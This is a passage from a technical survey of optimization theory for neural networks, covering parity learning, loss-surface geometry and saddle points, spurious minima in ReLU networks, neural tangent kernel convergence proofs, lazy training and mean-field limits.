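For the second condition, Shamir took smooth inputs, such as Gaussian ones, and targets that oscillate along one direction. In one example, the target is h(x) = cos(2πw\*·x), where w\* is an unknown vector, and the model has the same form with an adjustable vector w. The loss surface has a maximum at w = 0, global minima at w\* and −w\*, and no other points of zero gradient, so it has no spurious minima or saddles. But it is almost perfectly flat except near those three points, and in high dimensions a random start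 almost certainly lands in the flat region. Shamir proved that the same happens for periodic targets in general, whatever the network. Some other targets that depend on a single direction are much easier to learn.

He concluded that an explanation of practical success needs "a careful combination of assumptions" about both the inputs and the target.

### Sparse parities and hidden progress

A parity is much easier to learn if the secret subset is small. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30, so the variance argument limits the signal to 1/64 of G, compared with 1/33,000 of G for arbitrary subsets. For subsets of k bits out of n, the number of computational steps that statistical-query methods need grows roughly as n^k, which is large but may still be feasible when k is small.

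Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested how close SGD comes to this limit. They trained networks on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with fresh random examples at every step. The tests covered 15 combinations of architecture and activation function, mostly two-layer networks and single neurons, with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one step size gave perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), with a small constant α that depended on the architecture. The theory predicts this kind of growth, but the exponent increased for larger n, so the experiments do not show that SGD stays near the limit.

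In most runs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell abruptly. Two findings suggest that SGD was not searching at random before the drop. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, but none of a million runs on one small problem succeeded near the start. Runs with the same starting weights but different batches also finished at similar times.

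Barak and colleagues then measured the largest change in any of the network's weights since the start of training. This change kept growing during the plateau, even though the loss stayed flat, and it behaved differently on pure noise.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a single neuron whose weights all start at 1 and which is learning the parity of four bits out of 31. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient's magnitude is about 0.0025 for each of the four relevant bits and 0.0003 for each of the other 27. This difference is small, but it identifies the right subset from the first step. SGD needs many examples to distinguish it from noise, and the network's predictions hardly improve until the relevant weights have become large. Barak and colleagues proved that, for one idealized network trained by gradient flow, the error stays at or above 49% for almost all of the time before training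 succeeds.

This explanation is mechanistic, and experimenters have measured its intermediate stage, but the proof covers fewer cases than the experiments. For ordinary two-layer networks, the proof requires starting weights of ±1 and batches of about n^k examples, whereas the experiments succeeded even with one example at a time. SGD also learned when the experimenters flipped a constant fraction of the labels at random, which makes Gaussian elimination fail, so SGD was not imitating that algorithm.

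### Why an explanation has to include the data

Two-layer networks of ordinary width can learn a parity of three bits out of 30, but they make no visible progress on a random parity, which typically involves about 15 of the 30. The inputs, the kind of network and the update rule are the same in both cases, and only the target differs. An explanation based only on the number of parameters, the shape of the network or the noise in SGD therefore can't account for the difference in outcome.

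This conclusion applies to the population loss, since a large enough network can memorize the labels of a fixed training set. When Barak and colleagues reused a small set of examples, some networks fitted them early and learned the parity only much later.

### What might make natural data learnable

Poggio Lab's lectures propose that natural targets have compositional sparsity, meaning that they are chains of functions that each depend on only a few variables. A network with a matching structure can approximate such a target without an exponential number of parameters. The lectures conjecture that this property also helps SGD, but say the idea that sparsity is fundamental "may be wrong". Their example of data with no function to learn is a list of random names and telephone numbers.

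Parity is a counterexample to the simplest version of the conjecture. A parity of 30 bits is the parity of two smaller parities, which split the same way down to pairs of bits, so each part depends on only two variables. According to the lectures, a compositionally sparse decomposition always exists. If so, we cannot use the existence of such a decomposition to tell which targets SGD learns and which it does not.

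An experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggests that gradient descent also needs a usable signal about each part of the target separately. Each input was a set of k small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. One network trained on this label alone, while a second also received the slope of each line. The target had the same parts in both cases, but the first network learned much more slowly. For larger k it made no progress in 20,000 steps, while the second network trained for only 2,500.

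Natural data might provide such signals without extra labels. Let each bit be +1 or −1 and compare the target x₁x₂x₃ with the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. No single bit correlates with the first target, which is an ordinary parity, but x₁ correlates with the second from the start. Once the network has learned x₁, each remaining term is the previous term multiplied by one new bit. Theorists call such a target a staircase. A hierarchical target should be easier to learn if each level has its own detectable effect on the label, as in a staircase but not in a parity.

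The first step of a staircase is easy to find in real data. A linear classifier that looks only at raw pixels recognizes most handwritten digits, and counting how often each word occurs predicts text better than treating all words as equally likely. Neither would be possible if images and text were like a parity of many bits. These facts explain why the loss starts to fall, but they don't show that the later steps continue down to the losses that large networks reach.

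A proper test of the proposal would compute a number from a dataset before training and use it to predict how long SGD will take. For sparse parities, the size of the subset is such a number. Poggio Lab's lectures report no measurement of compositional sparsity on images or text. It is hard to know what to measure because natural data lacks a simple description, a gap Simon and colleagues noted in 2026.

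## Theorems on the shape of the loss surface

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that on a smooth loss, gradient descent with small enough steps can settle only at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. If every stationary point with a high loss were easy to leave, gradient descent would settle only where the loss is low. Many theorists have therefore tried to explain the success of SGD by the shape of the loss surface alone.

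### The coin-flip argument

The popular version of this idea relies on the surface having many dimensions. A surface over N parameters has N curvatures at each stationary point, and at a typical minimum all N are positive. If the sign of each curvature were an independent coin flip, a stationary point would be a minimum with probability 2^(−N), or about 10^(−30) for a hundred parameters. A network with a billion parameters would then almost never have a minimum for SGD to get stuck in.

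But the signs are not independent, because the curvatures are eigenvalues of a single matrix, the Hessian. The eigenvalues of a random matrix tend to repel each other, which makes them less likely to all have the same sign. In *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, Dean and Majumdar calculated that for an N × N symmetric matrix of Gaussian random numbers, the probability that all N eigenvalues are positive falls as exp(−0.2747N²). For N = 100 this is about 10^(−1193).

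That seems to strengthen the argument, but the Hessian at a stationary point is not just any random matrix. In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) studied random surfaces whose heights follow a joint Gaussian distribution. They found that the curvatures at a stationary point can all shift up or down together, by an amount that depends on the height. High stationary points are mostly saddles, while below a critical height almost all stationary points are minima. Overall, their formulas imply that about e^(−N) of the stationary points are minima. The coin-flip calculation therefore gives the wrong fraction and leaves out the connection between a stationary point's loss and whether it is a minimum, which is the more useful finding.

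A second problem is that, even if the signs were independent, the fraction of stationary points that are minima would tell us little about where training ends, because gradient descent moves away from saddles and towards minima. The earlier sum of d two-valley functions, one for each parameter, is an example. Each function has three stationary points, so the sum has 3^d, of which 2^d are minima. With a hundred parameters, fewer than one stationary point in 10¹⁷ is a minimum, yet gradient descent from a random start always ends at a minimum, and almost always at a spurious one.

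### Random surfaces as models of networks

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, proposed that Bray and Dean's result also describes neural networks. If so, local minima should have losses close to the lowest possible, and saddles should be the main obstacle to training, because the plateaus around them slow gradient descent.

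To test this, they looked for stationary points of a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images from two standard datasets. They used Newton's method, which can converge to saddles as well as minima. As predicted, the stationary points with higher errors had a larger share of negative curvatures. But the curvatures did not follow the predicted semicircular distribution, and many were close to zero. The experiment supports the link between loss and curvature in small networks, at least for the points that Newton's method finds.

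Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive the random surface from the network itself. They considered networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The output of such a network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output, in which each active path contributes the input's value times the weights along the path. They turned this sum into a spherical spin glass, a physicists' model of a magnet with irregular interactions, by making these assumptions:

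- The input values on different paths are independent Gaussian random numbers.
- Every path is active with the same probability, regardless of the input.
- The network has few distinct weights, spread almost evenly over its connections.
- The squares of the weights have a fixed average.

For large networks of this kind, the lowest stationary points lie in a band just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside the band falls exponentially with the size of the network. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that SGD reaches the band.

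They described their assumptions as "possibly unrealistic". In a network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, the 10,000 paths that start at each input share its value, but the model gives each of the million paths its own random number. A more basic problem is that the model's data contain no function to learn, so the model can't explain why a network learns a parity of three bits but fails on a parity of fifteen.

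Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the derivation to other activation functions and found that the exponential growth rates of the numbers of stationary points did not change. They took this as evidence that the result is not specific to ReLU units, but also as a limitation, because the choice of activation function can make a large difference in practice. They also noted that, unlike the Hessians of a spin glass, those of real networks have a few very large eigenvalues and many close to zero.

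*Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (Azaïs and Delmas, 2025) proves that even among high-dimensional Gaussian surfaces, the structure depends on how fast the volume of the region grows with the dimension. In one regime, stationary points form layers like those of the spin glass, while in another their expected number falls exponentially.

### Linear networks

The first exact results about actual networks were for linear ones. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum of a linear network with one hidden layer is global under squared loss. Kawaguchi extended the result to any depth in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016). As *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) sets out, every stationary point of a deep linear network that is not a global minimum is a saddle. The original theorems assume that no input is a linear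 combination of the others across the dataset, and that a certain matrix built from the inputs and targets has distinct eigenvalues. They do not assume that the data are random or that the network is wide.

However, the kinds of saddles depend on depth. According to *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), linear networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles, but deeper ones also have saddles without a direction of negative curvature. For example, with the usual single training example, the network f(x) = w₁w₂w₃x has loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², and every second derivative of this loss is zero at the origin.

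Gradient descent therefore takes much longer to leave the saddle. If all three parameters start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.5, it needs about 200 steps to reach a low loss. If they start a thousand times closer to zero, it needs about 200,000, whereas a similar change added only 17 steps in the two-parameter network.

### Networks with more units than examples

For nonlinear networks, the simplest positive result needs at least as many units in the last hidden layer as there are training examples. Let Φ be the table of that layer's activations, with a row for each of the n examples and a column for each unit, and let r be the list of the network's n errors. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient with respect to the output weights is

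Φᵀr / n

If Φ has full rank n, this gradient can be zero only when every error is zero, so every stationary point where Φ has full rank is a global minimum. For suitable smooth activation functions and distinct inputs, Φ has full rank except on a set of parameter settings with zero volume.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves a theorem of this form for a broader class of networks, but notes that gradient descent may still approach a stationary point in the exceptional set from outside the set. This gap is serious because isolated stationary points also have zero volume, so the exceptional set can contain all the bad ones. In the two-parameter network, Φ is the number a, and the exceptional set is the line a = 0. That line contains the only bad stationary point, the saddle at the origin, and every path along b = −a leads to that saddle.

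ReLU networks can have spurious local minima that fill regions of positive volume in parameter space. If the hidden units' biases are all very negative, every hidden unit outputs zero on every example, so small changes to the hidden weights don't change the loss. A sensible random initialization makes these plateaus very unlikely.

Other theorems rule out spurious valleys. A spurious valley is a connected region below some level of loss that does not contain a global minimum, so any path from it to a global minimum must first rise. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) distinguishes having no spurious valleys from having no spurious minima. If the loss falls from the edge of a plateau to the global minimum, the plateau contains spurious minima but no spurious valley. Conversely, a valley whose floor slopes down forever can be spurious without containing any minimum.

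Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna proved that a two-layer network with a convex loss on its outputs has no spurious valleys if the number of hidden units is at least the dimension of the space spanned by all the functions a hidden unit can compute. If each unit squares a weighted sum of 100 inputs, that dimension is 5,050. On n training examples, the dimension is at most n. For ReLU units and the population loss over continuous inputs, it is infinite, so the theorem does not apply. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a path exists along which the loss never rises, and gradient descent may take a different one.

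Language models are trained on far more tokens than they have units in any layer, so the conditions on width do not cover them.

### How noise helps with strict saddles

Near a strict saddle with curvature −γ in one direction, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the saddle in that direction by 1 + ηγ. A small displacement δ therefore grows to about 1 in roughly ln(1/δ)/(ηγ) steps. A random push of size δ in N dimensions has a component of about δ/√N in the escape direction, so the number of steps needed to escape grows only logarithmically with N.

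*Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge et al., 2015) proves that SGD with added noise reaches the neighbourhood of a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps, if the loss is smooth and all its saddles are strict. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin et al., 2017) proves that gradient descent with an occasional small random push reaches a point with a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature. The number of steps grows only as a power of the logarithm of N, the number of parameters. The proof assumes limits on how quickly the gradient and the Hessian change.

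Without noise, gradient descent can take extremely long to escape saddle points, even from an ordinary random start. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017), Du and colleagues constructed an example with a smooth surface and strict saddles. The path has to pass a series of saddles, one for each parameter. While the path is near one saddle, the parameter needed to leave the next one keeps shrinking towards zero.

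If the parameter shrinks at the same rate at which it later grows, leaving each saddle takes about as long as everything before it. The total time therefore doubles with every saddle, and thirty saddles multiply it by about a billion. Small random pushes keep the parameter from shrinking below the size of a push, which makes the total time polynomial.

### Saddles that attract SGD

Many of these theorems assume that noise persists at the saddle. SGD's sampling noise can vanish there, as it does at the origin in the two-parameter network, where the gradient is zero on every example. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that when the noise vanishes, SGD can converge to a saddle that full-batch gradient descent would leave.

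For example, suppose the two-parameter network has two equally common training examples, both with input 1, whose targets are 1 and −0.8. The average loss is lowest when ab = 0.1. The average curvature at the origin along the diagonal a = b is −0.1, so full-batch gradient descent moves away from the saddle. Suppose SGD instead uses one example at a time, with a step size of 0.5. Close to the origin, a step on the first example multiplies a + b by 1.5, and a step on the second multiplies it by 0.6. One step on each multiplies it by 0.9, so a + b shrinks towards zero over time. The difference a − b also shrinks, so SGD converges to the saddle. With a step size of 0.1, the two factors are 1.1 and 0.92, whose product is slightly above 1, so SGD escapes.

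Ziyin and colleagues proved a general condition for a single direction. If h is the curvature on a randomly chosen example, SGD that starts near the saddle converges to it when

E[ln|1 − ηh|] < 0

For moderately small steps, this means approximately that η > −2E[h]/E[h²]. In the example, the formula gives 0.244, and the exact value is 0.25. The average curvature has to be weak compared with its variation between examples, so such a saddle mainly stops a network from learning weak patterns. In the example, the loss is 0.410 at the saddle and 0.405 at the minimum.

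Symmetries of the network create many of these saddles. For instance, two identical hidden units in the same layer receive identical gradients on every batch, so sampling noise cannot separate them. Ziyin and colleagues compared saddles with and without noise in a ReLU network. SGD began to escape the saddles with noise at once in every run, but began to escape those without noise much later.

### Spurious minima in small ReLU networks

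Escaping saddle points guarantees reaching a global minimum only if there are no spurious local minima. Theorists have ruled these out for several simpler problems, including matrix completion, under suitable assumptions. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that some of the simplest nonlinear networks do have them.

Safran and Shamir studied networks trained to match a target network. The target is a sum of k ReLU units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length one, and the trained network is a sum of n ReLU units. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is the population loss, so limited data have no effect. When n equals k, the trained network can match the target exactly. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until it stopped at a point with positive loss. They then used guaranteed-precision arithmetic to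 check that the gradient there was tiny, that the curvature was positive in every direction, and that the curvature changed slowly enough that a true local minimum must lie nearby. This proved that spurious minima exist for every k from 6 to 20 when n = k.

The minima were also easy to reach. The table gives the share of 1,000 random starts that led to a verified spurious minimum.

| Units in the target | Same number in the trained network | One extra unit |
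|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra units, and up to 20 units in total, they found no spurious minima.

In the smallest case, with six units, five roughly match their targets while the sixth points partly in the opposite direction. The other five compensate, so turning the sixth slightly towards its target would raise the loss.

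The loss at these spurious minima is fairly low. With six units it averaged 0.025, about 98% below the best constant prediction's loss of about 1.02. With twenty units it averaged 0.033, about 99% below the constant prediction's loss of about 3.4. SGD can therefore reach a fairly low loss on a surface where it usually misses the global minimum.

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) explains the pattern by grouping the minima into families by how many units point the wrong way. For a target with 17 units, about 13% of 10,000 runs reached the global minimum when the trained network also had 17 units. With one extra unit, about 60% did. For two extra units, one table in the paper gives 99.6% and another gives 77.5%, so it is uncertain how much the second extra unit helps.

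Adding a unit can turn a minimum of the smaller network into a saddle by providing a direction in which the loss falls. With one extra unit, Huang and colleagues found no stable minima with a single misaligned unit, but minima with two or more misaligned units persisted. Some of these were new, in that adding an inactive unit to a minimum of the smaller network would not produce them. Sampling noise does not necessarily help SGD escape. They showed that with high-dimensional inputs, fresh examples and small enough steps, SGD follows gradient flow, so it gets stuck in the same minima.

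*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves that in the smallest case, where both networks have two units, gradient flow reaches the target from almost every starting point. Some other simple cases have local minima that are not global. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2026) classifies every stationary point of shallow networks with a cubic activation function, and the classification includes such minima even though the targets are only linear functions plus a constant.

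### Speed and starting points

Training can succeed even when the loss surface has bad stationary points, because such a point stops a run only if the run's path leads to it. With 20 units in both networks, about 5% of Safran and Shamir's runs still reached the global minimum.

A surface without spurious minima also does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a low loss. The surface for Shamir's cosine target has no spurious minima, yet gradient descent fails on it because it is almost flat nearly everywhere. Classifying the stationary points does not limit how flat the surface can be between them, so it does not limit how long training takes. The saddle-escape theorems do bound the time needed to reach an approximate local minimum, but the loss there may still be high.

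The starting point can matter as much as the surface. The twenty-parameter chain has no spurious minima, yet training it takes tens of thousands of times longer when every parameter starts at 0.5 than when they all start at 0.9. The surface is the same in both cases, so its stationary points cannot explain the difference.

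## Convergence proofs for very wide networks

In 2018 and 2019, several groups proved that gradient descent from a random start brings the training loss of a wide enough network to zero, and they bounded how long this takes. Their proofs follow the network's errors on the training examples from initialization onwards, rather than classifying the stationary points of the loss surface.

### How the errors change

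Suppose a network has one output and n training examples. Let rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ be its error on example i, and take half the sum of the squared errors as the loss, L = ½‖r‖². (Averaging over the examples instead would only slow training by a factor of n.) Gradient flow then moves the parameters at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ∇f(xⱼ; θ)

The output on example i changes at the rate ∇f(xᵢ; θ)·dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

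dr/dt = −Kr, with Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ; θ)·∇f(xⱼ; θ)

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much a correction to example j also changes the output on example i. The loss changes at the rate −rᵀKr. If the smallest eigenvalue of K never drops below some positive λ, then rᵀKr is at least λ‖r‖², which equals 2λL, and therefore

L(t) ≤ L(0)e^(−2λt)

This argument works on a non-convex surface, because it uses only the eigenvalues of K along the path.

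For the two-parameter network f(x) = abx with a single example at input 1, K is the number a² + b². On the run from (0.5, 0.5), K rises from 0.5 to 2, so the bound holds with λ = 0.5. On a run that starts on the line b = −a, K shrinks to zero along with the parameters, and the run ends at the saddle, where the loss is ½. A convergence proof of this kind has to show that the smallest eigenvalue of K starts positive and stays bounded away from zero.

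### Two examples with a fixed kernel

If K stays constant, the equation has an exact solution. Take two training examples with

K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

The inputs are similar, so correcting the output on one example moves the output on the other example half as far. The eigenvalues are 1.5 for equal errors and 0.5 for opposite errors.

Suppose both errors start at 1. Correcting each error also reduces the other, so both shrink as e^(−1.5t), and a hundredfold reduction takes ln(100)/1.5, or about 3.1 time units. If the errors start at 1 and −1, the corrections partly cancel, so the errors shrink as e^(−0.5t) and the same reduction takes about 9.2 units. With discrete steps of size 2/3, gradient descent removes the equal errors in one step but needs 12 steps to reduce the opposite errors a hundredfold.

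Starting errors of 1 and 0 are a mixture of the two cases. As training corrects the first error, it pushes the second from 0 to about −0.19 before bringing it back. The total loss falls throughout.

If the off-diagonal entries were 0.99 instead of 0.5, the smaller eigenvalue would be 0.01 and the opposite errors would take about 460 units. If the two inputs were identical, that eigenvalue would be zero and training could not fit different labels to them. The theorems therefore assume that the inputs are distinct, and their bounds on training time depend on how different the inputs are.

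### Why width keeps the kernel nearly fixed

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖφ(wₖ·x)

All the weights start at random values of size about 1. A sum of m terms with random signs has size about √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps the output at about 1. Each unit contributes about 1/m to each entry of K, which makes the entry an average over units. For large m, the entry is therefore close to the same value for any random starting weights.

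During training, each weight moves at a speed proportional to 1/√m. With m = 10,000 hidden units, a weight changes by about 1% while the output changes by about 1. The output can change this much because each of the m units shifts it by about 1/m in the same direction. K depends on averages of the weights, so it also changes by only about 1%.

This may look circular, because K stays nearly fixed only if the parameters barely move, and they barely move only if K keeps the errors shrinking. The proofs avoid the circle by considering the first moment at which the smallest eigenvalue would fall to half its starting value, λ₀. Until then, the errors shrink at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2), and the speed of the parameters is at most √Λ‖r‖, where Λ is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. The path up to that moment is therefore no longer than

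2√Λ‖r(0)‖/λ₀

The length of the parameters' path does not grow with m, but the distance they must travel to halve the eigenvalue does. In a wide enough network, the path is therefore too short for the eigenvalue to halve.

### How wide is wide enough

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018 and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Du and colleagues (2019) then proved convergence for full-batch gradient descent on deep networks of finite width. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2019) and Zou and Gu (2019) proved it for SGD as well.

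*A Deep Learning Theory*, a Microsoft Research summary by Allen-Zhu's team, describes two parts of the team's convergence proof for ReLU networks. The first shows that wherever the loss is large near the training path, the gradient is large too. But the loss has kinks, so a step along the negative gradient could still raise it. The second part therefore shows that width makes the loss surface "semi-smooth", which is enough for the steps to lower the loss. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

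These theorems required enormous widths, which Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, Song and colleagues, and Nguyen and Mondelli later reduced for particular architectures. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements without constants, logarithms, or the effects of depth and of how well separated the inputs are. The last column of the table evaluates them for CIFAR-10, which has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 numbers each. Because of the omitted factors, these values can be used to compare the theorems but not as actual width requirements.

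| Theorem | Hidden layers | Required width | For CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Many | n²⁴ | 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Zou and Gu | Many | n¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁷⁹ |
| Du and colleagues | Many | n⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | Many, one of them wide | n² | 2.5 billion |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One | n²/d | 810,000 |
| Song and colleagues | One | n^(5/3)/d | 22,000 |

So the most extreme requirements came from the method of proof. But even the better theorems do not cover language models trained in a single pass, which have too little width for their number of examples. K has a row for every example, but its rank is at most the number of parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter, at least 95% of its eigenvalues are zero, so λ is zero too.

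### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Liu, Zhu and Belkin put the argument in a more general form. A loss whose lowest value is zero satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition in a region if, for some positive μ, every point there has

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μL(θ)

Suppose that in some region the loss L is nonnegative and satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL for some μ > 0. The gradient can then be zero only where the loss is zero, so every stationary point in the region is a global minimum. If the gradient is also β-Lipschitz there, the descent lemma implies that each gradient step that stays in the region multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ, provided the step size η is at most 1/β. For the squared loss L = ½‖r‖², where r is the vector of residuals and J is its Jacobian with respect to the weights, ‖∇L‖² equals rᵀKr with K = JJᵀ. The condition therefore holds with μ equal to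 the smallest eigenvalue of K over the region, if that eigenvalue is positive.

The PL condition does not require convexity, which wide networks usually lack even close to a minimum. In the two-parameter example, the points (1.1, 1/1.1) and (1/1.1, 1.1) both have zero loss, but their midpoint has positive loss because the curve of minima bends. The PL condition still holds with μ = r² everywhere outside a circle of radius r around the origin.

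Liu, Zhu and Belkin proved that the condition holds in a ball around the random starting point if the network is wide enough. The required width grows with the number of examples and with the ball's radius raised to a power that increases with depth. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* argues that a single μ cannot describe every region that training may visit, because some runs converge more slowly than any exponential. For instance, extra units slow training when the target is a single ReLU unit. Xu and Du proved in 2023 that if the trained network has two or more units, the loss in this case can fall no faster than 1/t³.

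### What the kernel proof explains

The proof specifies where training starts, how long it takes and how it reduces the loss, while each of the earlier theorems about the loss surface left out at least one of these. The proof also gives one precise reason why extra parameters help, since K can have n positive eigenvalues only if the network has at least n parameters.

The theorems place almost no condition on the labels, so they apply to random labels as well as natural ones. This is consistent with experiments in which large networks memorized shuffled labels. The theorems do predict that random labels usually take longer to fit. If similar inputs have similar labels, the errors lie mostly along directions with large eigenvalues and shrink quickly. Random labels often differ between similar inputs, so more of the error lies along directions with small eigenvalues and shrinks slowly.

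A fixed kernel also explains why training can fail on the population loss. In a fully connected network of infinite width whose inputs are 30 random bits, written as ±1, K depends only on how many bits two inputs share. Every parity function is therefore an eigenvector, and parities of the same size have the same eigenvalue. If K is scaled so that its diagonal entries are 1, the eigenvalues, averaged over inputs, add up to 1. There are about 155 million parities of 15 bits, so each has an eigenvalue of at most 1 in 155 million. Reducing the error on one of them a hundredfold takes at least 700 million time units, on a scale where no error shrinks faster than e^(−t). For a parity of three bits, the lower bound is about 19,000 time units.

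The main weakness of the explanation is that it relies on the weights hardly moving. The activations of the hidden layers then hardly change either, so the network learns no features. It fits the data by combining features already present in its random starting weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach called this behaviour lazy training.

They also showed that it does not require great width. Consider the model

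f(x) = α(ab − 0.25)x

and start it at a = b = 0.5, where its output is zero. With the usual single example, whose target is 1, and with α = 1, both parameters have to rise to 1.118, and K grows fivefold. With α = 100, they only have to reach 0.510, and K grows by 4%. A large multiplier on the output makes even a small network lazy. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment of this kind with 200 hidden ReLU units and a target made of three. With a multiplier of 0.1, the units grew and turned towards the three target directions. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

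### Kernels compared with trained networks

A lazily trained network and its fixed kernel should make the same predictions, so comparing their accuracy on new data can help show whether a network's training was lazy. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora, Simon Du and colleagues computed the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. The kernel classified about 77% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The corresponding finite network, trained in the ordinary way but without batch normalization and similar aids, did about 6 percentage points better.

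On small datasets, kernels can instead outperform trained networks. In a later study, several of the same researchers trained on between 10 and 640 images from CIFAR-10 and found that a convolutional kernel beat ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, by 1 to 3 points. The network may not learn very good features from so few images. For some artificial targets, though, networks that learn features provably need far fewer examples than kernels do.

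These comparisons measure generalization, and both methods can fit their training data. But the 6-point gap suggests that the finite convolutional network did not reach low loss in the way the kernel proof describes.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a specific task, may be closer to the lazy regime. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are nearly linear in their parameters during fine-tuning. In one such study, Malladi and colleagues (2023) examined 14 language tasks and found that training often followed the kernel when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. A pretrained model already has useful features, so small changes to its weights may be enough. If so, the kernel proof could help explain why fine-tuning succeeds, but it would not explain how the model acquired those features in pretraining.

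### A wide limit in which features change

The factor 1/√m in the earlier network is a choice. Replace it with 1/m and multiply the step size by m to compensate for the smaller gradients:

f(x) = (1/m) Σₖ aₖφ(wₖ·x)

At the start, the random terms nearly cancel, so the output is close to zero. For the output to change by about 1, the typical unit's contribution now has to change by about 1, however many units there are. The weights and activations therefore change substantially even in the limit of infinite width.

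In that limit, one can describe the network by the distribution of its units' weights, much as physicists describe a gas by the distribution of its molecules' speeds. Each unit's weights change in response to the network's errors, which depend only on the distribution as a whole. Theorists call this the mean-field limit, and in 2018 several groups derived it for networks with one hidden layer.

In this description, the output is linear in the distribution of units, because mixing two populations of units half and half gives the average of their outputs. A loss that is convex in the output is therefore also convex in the distribution, even though it is not convex in the weights of the individual units.

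However, convexity does not guarantee convergence to a global minimum, because gradient flow can only change each unit's weights continuously and cannot replace one distribution with an arbitrary mixture. If all the units start with the same weights, they receive the same gradients and stay identical, so even an infinitely wide network behaves like one with a single unit.

### Chizat and Bach's theorem

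In 2018 Chizat and Bach found conditions that rule out such traps. They considered infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer under gradient flow. Besides some smoothness requirements, their main conditions are:

- The loss is convex in the network's output.
- A unit's contribution scales as a fixed power of its weights. For a ReLU unit, doubling all the weights, including the output weight, quadruples the contribution.
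- The starting distribution includes units pointing in every direction.

If the flow then converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution is a global minimum.

To see why, suppose the flow has settled at a distribution with a loss above the minimum. Because the loss is convex in the distribution, adding a small unit in some direction would lower it. The starting distribution covers every direction, and Chizat and Bach showed that the flow preserves this coverage, so some units already point close to that direction. The scaling condition ensures that these units grow, which contradicts the assumption that the flow had settled.

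The theorem allows feature learning, but it assumes that the flow converges and gives no bound on the convergence time or on the number of units a finite network needs. Its conditions also don't distinguish a parity of 3 bits from a parity of 15, so it cannot explain why SGD learns the first but not the second.

According to Tsipory and colleagues, the usual bounds on the difference between a finite network and its infinite-width limit grow exponentially with training time. More recent bounds grow more slowly but assume stability properties that real networks may not have. Adding random noise to the updates gives a definite rate of convergence, but the known bounds on that rate worsen exponentially as the noise decreases. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026) claims that for noisy training with one hidden layer, the squared distance between a network of N units and its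 limit stays of order 1/N at all times. This would justify using the limit to describe the finite network, but it would not show that either reaches a low loss.

Depth causes a separate problem. If each hidden layer averages its n inputs with random signs, it shrinks the signal by a factor of about √n, so four such layers with n = 10,000 shrink it by a factor of about 10⁸. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mean-field approach gave a global convergence theorem for three-layer networks, but that in networks with more than four layers the features and gradients vanished in the infinite-width limit.

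### A scaling for deep networks

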